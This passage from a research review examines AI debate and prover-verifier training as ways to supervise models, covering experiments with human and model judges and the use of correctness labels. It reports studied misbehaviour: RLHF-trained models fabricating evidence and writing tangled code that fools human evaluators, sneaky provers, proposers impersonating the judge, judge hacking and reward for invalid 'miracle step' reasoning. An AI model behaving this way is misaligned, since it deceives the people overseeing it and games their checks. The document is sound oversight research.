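The translator kept almost all of the solver's accuracy, but this was easy because its prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with that answer. The result shows that the explanation need not reduce accuracy, but not that the explanation is any good. Kim and Lee ran no tests with people.

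One of their published samples gives reason for doubt. A library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many on the next, and the problem asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator correctly calculated 126 books for the second day, then gave the answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator did the same calculation and gave 126 as the answer. The two explanations contain nearly the same steps, and the faithful one omits the addition a reader would need to tell which answer is right.

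The translator also has to explain the solver's wrong answers, which make up 43% of the total. In training, Kim and Lee used the correctness label to penalise translations that made a wrong answer unusually convincing. A new problem has no label, so the reader has to rely on whatever the translator learned from this training.

The size of the tax is uncertain too. Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game used different models and training methods from the original and stopped after four rounds. They also note that its prover could not reason privately before writing, which alone could have caused much of the loss. Kirchner and colleagues likewise think their own measurement may overstate the tax.

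### Debate among equals

Other systems train models on known answers to take part in cooperative debates, where several copies read one another's solutions and revise their own. In Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, described by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Learning from Self-Debate*, one model practises both steps:

1. The model writes eight solutions to a problem. Each earns +1 if the final answer is correct and −1 if it isn't.
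2. The training program picks two of the solutions, in the more successful version one with the most common answer and one with the second most common.
3. The model reads both and writes several new solutions, which earn +1 or −1 in the same way.
4. The algorithm updates the model on both sets of solutions.

Liu and colleagues tested groups of five copies of a model on four sets of competition problems. The table gives average accuracies for Qwen3-8B-Base, the largest model they trained.

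| Training | One copy | Majority vote of five | Vote after one round of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | 52.7% | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Self-debate | 56.3% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

Debate slightly hurt the model with ordinary training and helped the one trained to debate. Some of the improvement may come from extra training data, since self-debate adds up to eight more solutions per problem. Further rounds of debate usually helped at first and then lowered accuracy, which Liu and colleagues attribute partly to the copies becoming more alike. If the correlation between $N$ copies' answers is $\rho$, their vote is roughly equivalent to a vote among $N / (1 + (N-1)\rho)$ independent copies, so five copies with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

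Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, trained separate generators and critics from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Three generators answer a problem, and three critics read those answers and write their own. Both kinds of model earn

$$R = 2R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{len}},$$

where $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The length term ranges from +0.5 for the shortest correct answer to −0.5 for the longest, and it can't be positive for a wrong answer. For critics, the algorithm then subtracts twice the generators' accuracy on that problem, $2\,\text{acc}_G$. Ignoring length, if one generator in three was right, a correct critic gets +1.33 and a wrong one gets −0.67. If all three were right, these become 0 and −2.

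Pulici and colleagues intend this subtraction to teach critics to correct the generators instead of copying them. But the generators' accuracy is fixed before the critic writes, so, like the label on an assigned side, it is the same for every response. In ordinary policy-gradient training, subtracting it can make the updates more or less noisy but doesn't give the critic a new goal.

The results fit this reading. The full system averaged 41.9% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.9% for untrained copies in the same roles. Critics trained with the algorithm's standard calculation reached 41.1%, which is not significantly different from the full system's result (p = 0.095). The trained critics corrected the generators on 19.6% of questions, compared with 18.5% for the untrained model and 19.3% for another model that was no more accurate than the untrained one. Pulici and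 colleagues did not compare their system with simple voting or untrained debate using the same amount of compute.

Neither system tests whether a weaker judge can supervise stronger debaters. In self-debate, equally capable copies of a model choose the answer by vote, and MADA-RL's score is the average accuracy of the critics' own answers. No model is rewarded for persuading another, so training gives none of them an incentive to mislead. Pulici and colleagues say they use "debate" in this cooperative sense, not in the 2018 proposal's sense. A weaker judge might find the resulting arguments clear, or might be unable to follow them, as people were unable to follow solutions from the model that Kirchner and colleagues trained only for correctness.

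### What a label protects

The main advantage of a correctness label is that the judge's mistakes can't change it. Under the gated reward, a wrong solution never earns a helpful prover more than a right one, even if the verifier is completely fooled. The rewards in self-debate and MADA-RL leave the judge out, so debaters can't learn to corrupt them by becoming more persuasive. The protection depends on giving the label priority, though. The relative reward includes the label but can still score a convincing wrong solution above a correct one.

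This protection is available only when somebody knows the answer. Kirchner and colleagues had labels for every training problem and list this as a limitation. They hope that a model trained to be clear on labelled problems will stay clear on others, but they trained on only one dataset and did not test this. A developer would have to rely on that hope for the tasks that motivated debate, such as open-ended research.

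### Right answers from bad reasoning

Training on final-answer labels also rewards any reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, even if the reasoning is invalid. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. A solution has a "miracle step" when it suddenly states the right result after invalid work. When they made the model guess without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those where it had reached the right answer through other kinds of flawed reasoning. This suggests that the model has sometimes memorized the answer and writes a derivation to fit it.

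In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined solutions from three models and found flawed reasoning in 20–40% of those with right answers. When they trained one model on final answers, its accuracy rose, but the share of its right answers reached through flawed reasoning stayed near 30%. Rewarding only the final answer reinforces wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer and penalises correct steps in solutions that don't. In 1,000 solutions examined in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct.

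Some evidence is more encouraging. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that the share of right answers backed by correct reasoning rose from the start of training and kept rising. That is plausible, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often. If sound reasoning succeeds 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 30%, sound reasoning receives three times as much reward on average. But correctness labels reward all solutions that reach the right answer equally, so the pressure towards good reasoning weakens when shortcuts often work.

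Shortcuts work most often when there are few answers to choose from, a problem that *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) analyses. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and succeed, and the rest end in a random guess. Lucky guesses then make up a quarter of the rewarded attempts when there are two possible answers, as in the QuALITY debates, and about 14% when there are four.

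Grading the reasoning can help. Mang and colleagues rewarded solutions according to a rubric for each problem, which reduced miracle steps by 71%. Ding and colleagues trained a small model to detect flawed reasoning and gave +1 for a right answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a right answer with a detected flaw and −1 for a wrong answer. Both methods bring back a judge that can make mistakes. Ding and colleagues found that many existing models were too critical, flagging trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions. Their scheme always rewards a right answer more than a wrong one, even when the detector makes such mistakes, but a model could still learn to hide flaws in its reasoning from the detector.

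## Evidence from human judges

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI, but no published study appears to have trained debaters directly on human verdicts. Carro and colleagues' October 2026 review of the field lists three studies that trained debaters, the latest by Kenton and colleagues (2026), and all three used model judges. Arnesen and colleagues came closest to using human verdicts directly, by training their model judge on them before it scored any training debates.

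The time needed to collect human verdicts is a likely reason that debaters have not been trained on them. One of Wells and colleagues' training runs required 51,200 verdicts, because it had 100 steps, each with 64 problems debated eight times. Khan and colleagues took over a thousand hours to collect 6,476 human judgements. At that pace, people would have needed about 8,000 hours to judge the training run. The human evidence instead comes from people judging debaters that were not learning from their verdicts, and from one study that trained single models on substitutes for human ratings.

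### Skilled people on both sides

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate QuALITY questions in front of human judges who could not read the story. The 19 participants acted as both debaters and judges, and 12 of them were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Judges could question the debaters after each round and decided when to end the debate.

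The debaters' scoring resembled verdict reward. Each debater's score was $\log_2 p$, where $p$ was the judge's final probability for that debater's answer, so a final probability of 0.7 gave that debater −0.51 and the opponent −1.74. The judge's score was $\log_2$ of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Participants competed on leaderboards, but their pay didn't depend on their scores. They saw the correct answer after each session, so judges could learn from correctness labels, although the debaters' scores depended only on verdicts.

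Michael and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4 in place of the human speakers. Judge accuracy was as follows.

| Speakers | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

They read this as a sign that debate improves and consultancy gets worse as speakers become more skilled, as happened in Khan and colleagues' selection experiments. The evidence for this trend is weak. The 10-point gap between human debate and human consultancy is significant (p = 0.04), but GPT-4's results don't differ significantly from either. The researchers also introduced consultancy and the GPT-4 speakers months after they began collecting human debates, so the conditions differed in more than the speakers' skill.

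GPT-4 was poor at persuading judges of wrong answers. When it acted as a consultant, judges chose the right answer 87% of the time if it defended the wrong one, and 74% of the time if it defended the right one. Human consultants defending wrong answers misled judges 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4.

Accuracy also doesn't show how much overconfidence lowered judges' scores. The average score in human consultancy was −1.24, worse than the −1 a judge would have got by declaring 50% at the start and stopping. A judge who gives the correct answer only 5% loses 4.3 points, which cancels the gains from several correct verdicts. Human debate did better, at −0.89, but judges who were at least 95% confident were still right only 88% of the time. When a reward is based on the judge's confidence, an overconfident mistake gives the debater arguing for the wrong answer nearly the maximum reward.

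### Why judges picked the wrong answer

Both Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues read the debates that judges got wrong and recorded the causes, often several per debate.

| Cause | Human debaters (Michael) | Model debaters (Khan) |
|---|---|---|
| True side used its evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Judge relied on a false intuition | 29% | 5% |
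| True side did not answer its opponent | 21% | 26% |

Michael and colleagues' percentages come from only about two dozen debates. In another 25% of those debates, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other. Requiring a second round would prevent this.

Weak debating by the honest side is the most encouraging of these causes, because training on verdicts should reduce it. But training should also improve the dishonest side, and a table of judges' errors can't show how much better that side could get. When a dishonest debater misses a winning argument, the judge usually gets the answer right, so the debate isn't in the table. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that there may be strong dishonest strategies their debaters didn't find.

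In consultancy, judges made mistakes mainly because they failed to extract key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. This failure contributed to 52% of mistakes with human consultants and 74% with AI consultants. More skilled consultants would presumably hide evidence better.

Michael and colleagues did not tell judges to punish lies heavily, but judges usually ruled against any debater they caught in an obvious lie. Even so, at least one debater defending the correct answer lied on purpose, believing it would help them win.

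### Model debaters in front of people

Khan and colleagues tested whether people could judge debates between models. They recruited 30 judges and kept 21 based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations, without using correctness labels. In the main test, these judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

People were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Without a transcript they were right 60% of the time, though on a different set of 24 questions. The 10-point advantage of debate over consultancy matches what Michael and colleagues found. It is less than half the 22 points that Khan and colleagues measured with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, because people were much less often fooled by a single speaker than the model was.

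Letting judges comment and ask questions between rounds made no difference to their accuracy in debate. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since questions should direct the debaters to whatever the judge is unsure about. The result is convenient for training because a judge who only reads finished transcripts is cheaper.

Judges' confidence was more informative than in the earlier study. These judges were somewhat underconfident in debates, whereas GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident on the same transcripts. Discarding debate verdicts below 75% confidence left 65% of the verdicts, of which 94% were correct. Pooling up to six people's verdicts on a question, weighted by confidence, raised debate accuracy to between 95% and 98%. A developer could use either method to get more accurate rewards from people, but each reward would require more judging.

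However, the debaters had not adapted to these judges. A GPT-4-Turbo selector had chosen each speech from 16 candidates, so any optimisation favoured speeches that the model would select. Selecting speeches by human approval might have exposed weaknesses in human judgement that the model doesn't share.

A smaller experiment suggests that human and model judges do favor different things in a debater. Khan and colleagues showed people debates by two weaker debaters, whose Elo ratings with model judges were 79 and −60, compared with 141 for the main debater. Human accuracy was lower with both, which fits the claim that stronger debaters help. But the two weaker debaters produced very similar results with people, even though the gap between their ratings was more than twice the gap between the better one and the main debater.

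### One model trained for approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model against a reward model, a second model that imitates human ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects people's judgement when there is no opposing speaker. Their models either answered two-option reading questions from QuALITY with a supporting argument or wrote programs. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on the human verdicts from Khan and colleagues' study and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how people check code.

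People then judged outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes per reading question, with access to the story, and ten minutes per program. Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs, but the judges approved outputs more often after training.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, from Khan's human verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
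| Reading, from general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained reading models fabricated more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set.

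Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness labels, so their study is a rare comparison of the two kinds of reward with human evaluators. With labels, correctness rose, and the number of wrong outputs that people approved increased far less than after training on judge verdicts. On the reading task, though, training on labels did not improve the explanations, which often left evaluators unsure. Kirchner and colleagues' correctness-only training also improved answers without making them easier to check.

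The reading results have a serious flaw. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the training code cut each story to under 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story, and they also lacked the opposing speaker and verified quotations that Khan and colleagues' judges had in debates. The model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't identify it, so training could improve little except persuasiveness.

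Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences using a newer model that reasoned before answering, and they gave the full story to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions. The programming run had a milder form of the problem, with about a third of its prompts cut short.

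The original measurements still show that people can become worse at judging a model after it trains on a substitute for their approval. They don't establish that ordinary RLHF has this effect, or that human verdicts caused it. The study also didn't test whether a critic would have exposed the invented evidence, because no version included an opponent.

### Correcting beliefs people already hold

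On QuALITY, judges start with almost no opinion. Carro and colleagues instead chose topics in science and technology, such as supersonic flight and 3D-printed organs, so that roughly half of the participants would start with a false general belief, for example that reliable supersonic aircraft have never existed. Each participant picked one of two specific statements, then either read three rounds of debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single consultant, and then chose again. The human study had 507 participants, including those in the group formats.

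Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 people (p = 0.028). Nineteen people switched to the true statement and four switched away from it. Consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after), but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. A consultant trained on judge verdicts could therefore earn reward by making judges more confident without making them more accurate.

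The result is weaker than it looks, because with 92 people, 57.6% is not reliably above the 50% expected from guessing, and the debate group started 10 points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. Two other groups read debates and answered before discussing them with others. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 people rose from about 48% to 59%. That is clearly better than guessing but far below the 84–88% on QuALITY, where debaters could show the judge verified quotations.

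Carro and colleagues also gave debates from the same set to model judges. The table shows some of the results for models that were not told what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among these models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Most of the model judges were still far more accurate than people after the debate. They probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so they had fewer mistakes for debate to correct. The finding that people correct themselves through debate, while weaker models do not, is therefore about the change in accuracy and is weak evidence about who judges better.

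To give the models something to correct, Carro and colleagues instructed some of them to hold the false general belief. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. Accuracy among people who actually held such beliefs rose from 20% to 44%. The comparison is imperfect because the instructions told models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the reasons were strong enough. A model that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction.

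### Can a model stand in for a human judge?

Model judges can overstate or understate debate's benefits. Khan and colleagues' model judge exaggerated debate's advantage over consultancy, while the results with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge in Carro and colleagues' study would have suggested that debate doesn't help at all. Arnesen and colleagues found that winning debates with one model judge predicted winning with another, but they did not test whether it predicted winning with human judges.

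A model judge can match people's average accuracy and still be a poor substitute for them in training, because it may make different mistakes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports accuracies of 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for ordinary model judges on claims about COVID-19. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time could agree on as few as 40% of two-answer questions, and a debater trained against one would then learn little about the other's mistakes. Models given human-like personas were more accurate, at 78.5%, but this does not make them closer imitations of the human judges.

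Wen and colleagues checked this more directly for programming. Their substitute reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person and another. But the reward, like the people, relied on a few simple tests, and training exploited this weakness in both. A substitute that closely imitates human judges can show a developer how people would be fooled, but training models on it may produce models that fool people.

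Debate research still lacks a check in which people judge the same debates as the model judge at several points in training. At the pace of Khan and colleagues' judges, 200 human verdicts would take about 31 hours. Comparing them with the model's verdicts would show whether the debaters were still persuading both kinds of judge, and comparing them with correctness labels would show whether people were becoming less accurate too.

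## Where correctness labels enter training that is meant to do without them

A study can leave correctness labels out of the debater's reward and still depend on them elsewhere. Researchers may use known answers to choose the questions, train the judge or pick the best prompt. A developer working on an unsolved problem would have no known answers to use in these ways.

### Five entry points

Labels can enter a debate experiment in five places:

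1. Building the questions: known answers decide which questions and answer options the debaters get.
2. Training the judge: the judge learns from correct answers, either directly or through people who have seen them.
3. Computing the reward: the label changes the number that the training algorithm receives.
4. Tuning and choosing checkpoints: researchers compare prompts, settings or saved versions of the model (checkpoints) by accuracy and keep the best.
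5. Evaluation: researchers use the answers to report how well the judge or the proposer did.

Evaluation only measures the debater, while the other four affect what it learns or which version the developer keeps. But evaluation becomes tuning if somebody changes a prompt because of a result and trains again.

The ways correctness labels enter training differ in how much information about the correct answers they can pass on. Using labels to choose among 16 prompts passes on at most four bits, because $\log_2 16 = 4$, while training a judge on 1,000 two-answer questions can pass on up to 1,000 bits. Tuning therefore can't teach a debater many individual answers, but a single tuning choice can decide whether training works at all, as the word limit on critiques did at Google DeepMind.

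The table shows where labels entered six studies that rewarded or selected debaters by verdict.

| Study | Questions | Judge training | Reward or selection score | Tuning and checkpoints | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 run | True answer paired with a distractor | Correct answers | None | Judge accuracy checked before training began | Judge accuracy |
| Khan and colleagues | True answer paired with a distractor, after filtering by readers' accuracy | Human judges saw answers to easy practice questions | None | Prompts by win rate, speech selector partly by accuracy | Judge accuracy |
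| Arnesen and colleagues | True answer paired with a distractor | Verdicts of people who had seen correct answers | None | Settings by win rate, judge model partly by accuracy | Judge accuracy |
| Qwen debaters on MATH, 2026 | Problems with known answers | None | None, except in RLVR | Prompts by the match between reward and accuracy | Proposer and judge accuracy |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Problems with known answers | None | None, except in RLVR and the critic-only runs | Debate formats and peak checkpoint by accuracy | Proposer accuracy and judge correlation |
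| Arcadia Alignment | Chosen by the debater's measured accuracy | None | None | None reported | Proposer accuracy |

The reward column is nearly empty, so these are verdict-reward studies in the strict sense. In one borderline case, Arnesen and colleagues compared two ways to read their judge's confidence and chose the better calibrated one. Checking calibration normally requires correctness labels, because it means comparing the judge's confidence with how often the judge is right. If they used labels for this, the labels helped to choose the scale of the reward, but not the reward for any particular speech.

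### Labels and other outside checks

Debaters can also learn from outside facts that do not reveal which answer is right. Khan and colleagues used a checker that looks for an exact match for each quotation in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It treats both sides alike and would work even on a question that nobody had answered, whereas a correctness label gives the right answer and so requires a known one.

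The checker still affects what wins, provided the judge pays attention to it. Khan and colleagues altered 150 debates so that one side's verified quotations appeared unverified, and found that with their early prompts the judge believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. After they rewrote the judge's instructions, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotations were marked unverified and low when the right side's were. They scored this test with correctness labels, but a developer could run it without labels by marking a randomly chosen side's quotations as unverified and checking whether the judge moved towards the other side.

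Other subjects need different checks. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues suggest running code in debates about programs, linking to web pages for open-ended questions, and even proposing real experiments for the judge to carry out.

Whether a check amounts to a correctness label depends on the question it settles. If two debaters disagree about what a program prints for one input, running it on that input settles only that claim, but running it on all the hidden tests settles whether the program is correct, which is the label. In Arcadia Alignment's Lean tasks, the judge had to predict whether a proof would pass Lean's checker, so letting the judge run the checker would have given it the label.

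### Questions that always have a right answer

In every QuALITY debate, exactly one of the two options is correct, because the researchers used the correctness label to choose the pair. Khan and colleagues also used only questions that every untimed reader had found answerable and unambiguous, and that took more than a glance at the text to answer. For the human trials, they manually removed questions with options such as "none of the above".

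Debaters trained on such questions never see a case where neither side deserves to win, so judges can safely assume that one side does. But the filtering was imperfect. After debates on similarly filtered questions, Michael and colleagues' debaters rated the labelled answer as completely arguable 10% of the time and as more likely wrong than right another 3% of the time.

A developer without correctness labels could sample answers from the model until two disagree and assign a debater to each. Suppose the model is right 30% of the time and its wrong answers are all different. Two samples are both right 9% of the time, and the developer would discard those pairs. Exactly one is right 42% of the time and both are wrong 49% of the time, so more than half of the debates (49 out of 91) would be between two wrong answers. In those debates, training on verdicts would still reward the debater whose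 wrong answer the judge found more convincing.

The judge could be allowed to leave such debates undecided. Michael and colleagues want judges to report low confidence when a debate has not informed them, and under the plan for Anthropic's 2023 run, debates could also end without a decision. This helps only if the judge recognises that both cases are weak. In preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, debates that permitted draws did no better than using the judge without a critic.

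The proposer-and-critic format avoids the problem of two false options, since the judge can reject a wrong proposal. But it can still rely on known answers. Kenton and colleagues told the proposer in its prompt that all the questions were solvable. They could promise this because each question had a reference answer. When the proposer said a question was flawed, the judge could in principle dismiss the claim as an evasion. In open-ended research, some questions are flawed, and the judge would have to work out which ones.

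Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment used correctness labels to select questions by difficulty. They kept those that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in one to four of eight attempts (accuracy above 5% and no higher than 60%). They wanted to leave room for improvement, but the filter also made it likely that a larger sample would contain a correct solution for the judge to pick. If a model never solves a problem, the judge has only wrong solutions to choose from, and its verdicts can only favour the most persuasive of them.

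They repeated the analysis on 30 randomly chosen questions that the model had solved in some but not all of 50 attempts. The general trends held, although this set also left out every question the model could never solve. A filter that doesn't use labels could keep questions on which the model's answers disagree. That would remove many easy questions, but it could not separate questions the model sometimes solves from those on which it makes many different mistakes.

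### Who taught the judge

Anthropic trained its 2023 judge directly on correct answers. Arnesen and colleagues trained theirs on human verdicts from 851 debates and 760 consultancies, and they describe the gain in judge accuracy as needing no ground-truth signal. That is accurate for the debaters' reward, but the people who gave those verdicts had learned from correctness labels.

Some of the verdicts came from Michael and colleagues' experiment, in which everyone saw the correct answer after every session. The researchers wanted judges to improve as much as possible in a limited number of debates, and they note that such feedback may be unavailable when developers use debate in practice. The rest came from Khan and colleagues' experiment, in which judges saw correct answers during a week of practice on 24 easy questions about magazine articles, but not when they moved on to the hard questions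 about stories.

The labels therefore reached Arnesen and colleagues' debaters in three steps. People learned from the correct answers, the judge model learned from those people's verdicts, and the debaters learned from the judge. The size of this influence is unknown because the study had no comparison judge tuned on the verdicts of people who had received no feedback. It may be modest, since about a tenth of the verdicts were wrong and the judge model learned from them uncorrected.

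Khan and colleagues chose easy practice questions because they wanted a method that could carry over from easy tasks with labels to hard tasks without them. They also screened their judges without labels, by agreement and the quality of explanations. They checked accuracy only afterwards, and it ranked the judges in much the same order as agreement had.

A developer without labels could copy this procedure but not the final check. Selecting judges by agreement identifies good ones when most judges are right, but on a subject where most people share a misconception, it would remove the few who don't.

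The other studies used judge models without further training, but the companies that built those models had probably already trained them on many problems with known answers. Researchers may also use labels to choose a judge by its accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues rejected weaker judges after results close to chance, and Khan and colleagues advise using a judge at least as capable as GPT-4-Turbo. Without labels, a developer might keep a judge that was little better than guessing, because a debater's win rate can rise even when the judge is bad.

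### Tuning by win rate or by accuracy

Correctness labels can mislead as well as help when choosing prompts, which is why Khan and colleagues tuned their debaters' prompts by win rate. When they gave the debater with the wrong answer a separate prompt with advice on deception, judge accuracy went up, usually because that debater then admitted its answer was wrong. Choosing prompts by accuracy would have favoured this one, although it is useless on a question where nobody can tell a debater that its answer is false.

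Concessions lower a debater's win rate, so tuning by win rate discourages them without correctness labels. When the researchers made a small change to the wording of the consultants' prompt, concessions spread to another 3% of the questions.

Their tuning made some use of correctness labels. They matched the model that selected speeches to the model that judged them, partly because this pairing gave higher judge accuracy than the alternative. That choice affected which speeches entered the debates.

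Arnesen and colleagues also used win rate to choose the reward formula and the learning rate for the second round of training. This approach is weak because judge hacking also raises the win rate. Their test with a second judge gives some protection and needs no labels, but it fails if the two judges share a weakness.

The 2026 study of Qwen debaters on MATH, by contrast, used correctness labels before training. Its researchers adjusted the prompts for the debaters and the judge, looking for sensible behaviour and a high correlation between the proposer's reward and its accuracy. The training algorithm never used labels, but they had helped the researchers select a starting point where the judge's verdicts tended to favour accurate answers. A developer without labels could read transcripts for bad behaviour but could not calculate this correlation. The judge still deteriorated later, because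 the researchers had measured the correlation on debaters that had not yet trained against that judge.

Kenton and colleagues used accuracy to compare whole methods and found that pairwise comparisons, numbered steps and untrained critics did not help. They could partly see the need for a word limit without labels, because critiques kept growing and the critic won almost every debate. But a critic should win almost every debate if almost every solution is wrong, so they needed labels to know that this critic was defeating correct solutions.

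### Stopping without labels

Researchers also use correctness labels to choose a stopping point. Kenton and colleagues pooled accuracy over a short moving window of checkpoints and took the peak of each training run to be the point where the lower end of the estimated range was highest. They reported accuracy at that point on the same validation problems they had used to choose it.

Choosing a checkpoint and measuring its accuracy on the same problems tends to overstate that accuracy. Suppose a model's true accuracy stays at 74% throughout training, and researchers measure it 20 times with independent errors and a standard error of one point. The highest measurement will average almost 76%. This effect applies to every method in the comparison, and pooling neighbouring checkpoints and using the lower end of the range both reduce it. Still, a developer without labels to identify the best checkpoint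 can't count on reaching these peaks.

Pairing debaters from different points in training could help with deciding when to stop. When Kenton and colleagues did this, consistent improvement ended at about the time accuracy levelled off. The test can show that debaters have stopped gaining on each other, but not whether they have learned mathematics or persuasion. It also needs an opponent, so it could not have helped them decide when to stop the run with only a judge.

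Transcripts can reveal some tricks. In the judge-only runs, a text search would have caught the comments that the proposer wrote and passed off as the judge's, and a word count would have caught the real judge's shrinking explanations. But a developer has to know what to search for, and checks like these would not catch a subtle false step in a proof.

It may be better to mix some problems with known answers into the unlabelled ones and use them only to check progress, as the researchers who trained the Qwen debaters mention. If each check used different problems, it would need about 640 labelled ones for a fall in accuracy from 75% to 70% to equal two standard errors. Reusing the same problems would take fewer.

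The labelled problems would have to resemble the rest of the training tasks. A trick that works on many kinds of problem, such as impersonating the judge, would probably show up on the labelled ones too. But if a model learned to flatter a judge's taste in research proposals, its accuracy on mathematics could stay the same.

### Training a judge on labelled tasks and then freezing it

The report on Anthropic's 2023 run proposed a way to use labels where they exist and verdict reward where they don't:

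1. Collect many tasks with reliable answers.
2. Train debaters on verdicts from these tasks, while training the judge on the correct answers.
3. Freeze the judge and move to a kind of task it has not seen.
4. Continue training debaters on the frozen judge's verdicts, probably with a separate copy of the model.
5. Use hidden labels for the new task to test whether the judge becomes reliable as the debaters improve.

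None of the studies in the table carried out this plan. Arnesen and colleagues froze a tuned judge, but they tuned and used it on the same reading task. Kenton and colleagues used a frozen judge on mathematics without first training it to judge debates on another subject. These studies therefore leave untested whether skill in judging one kind of debate carries over to another while the debaters are still adapting to the judge.

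A judge may instead learn habits specific to the labelled task. Michael and colleagues point out that their judges were predicting which answer the question's writer had marked as correct, including any mistakes the writer might have made. This skill is useful on QuALITY but not on questions that have no such writer. Anthropic's control, in which a judge saw the questions but no arguments, can detect part of this problem. If that judge also becomes accurate on new questions, it is inferring the answers from patterns in the questions.

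Michael and colleagues also warn that a judge model might ignore the debate and answer from memory. Many of the QuALITY stories are in the public domain, so a judge could have read them in earlier training. Such a judge would do well on the labelled tasks but have no way to decide a new task that went beyond its knowledge. Researchers could test for this by keeping the question fixed and replacing strong arguments with weak ones. If the verdicts hardly change, the judge isn't using the debate.

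Freezing the judge also leaves it unable to respond to new tricks, though it keeps the defences it has already learned. At Anthropic, training the judge alongside the debaters had stopped them from winning with stock phrases. Freezing would end this joint training just as the debaters began training on tasks where nobody could see them cheat.

Michael and colleagues propose to keep updating the judge with human verdicts as the debaters improve and move to new subjects. They also suggest training it on human confidence instead of the correct answers, or on a mixture of the two. This could catch new tricks that people notice, but it would require continual human work. It would also teach the judge any mistakes that people make consistently, and on a task without known answers, nobody could correct those mistakes.

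The plan's one advantage is that, by Rad and colleagues' equation, the judge only needs to accept correct answers more often than wrong ones on the new task, even if it is not very accurate. If a judge accepts 60% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, a sample of about 48 of each is enough to put the difference two standard errors from zero.

Fewer than 100 expert labels could therefore show whether a frozen judge gives a useful signal at the start of a new task, while training the judge on that task might take thousands. The check would become outdated as the debaters changed, so the developer would need new labels for their later outputs. For the hardest tasks, where even experts can't produce 100 reliable labels, the developer would have to trust that the judge's skill had carried over to the new task.
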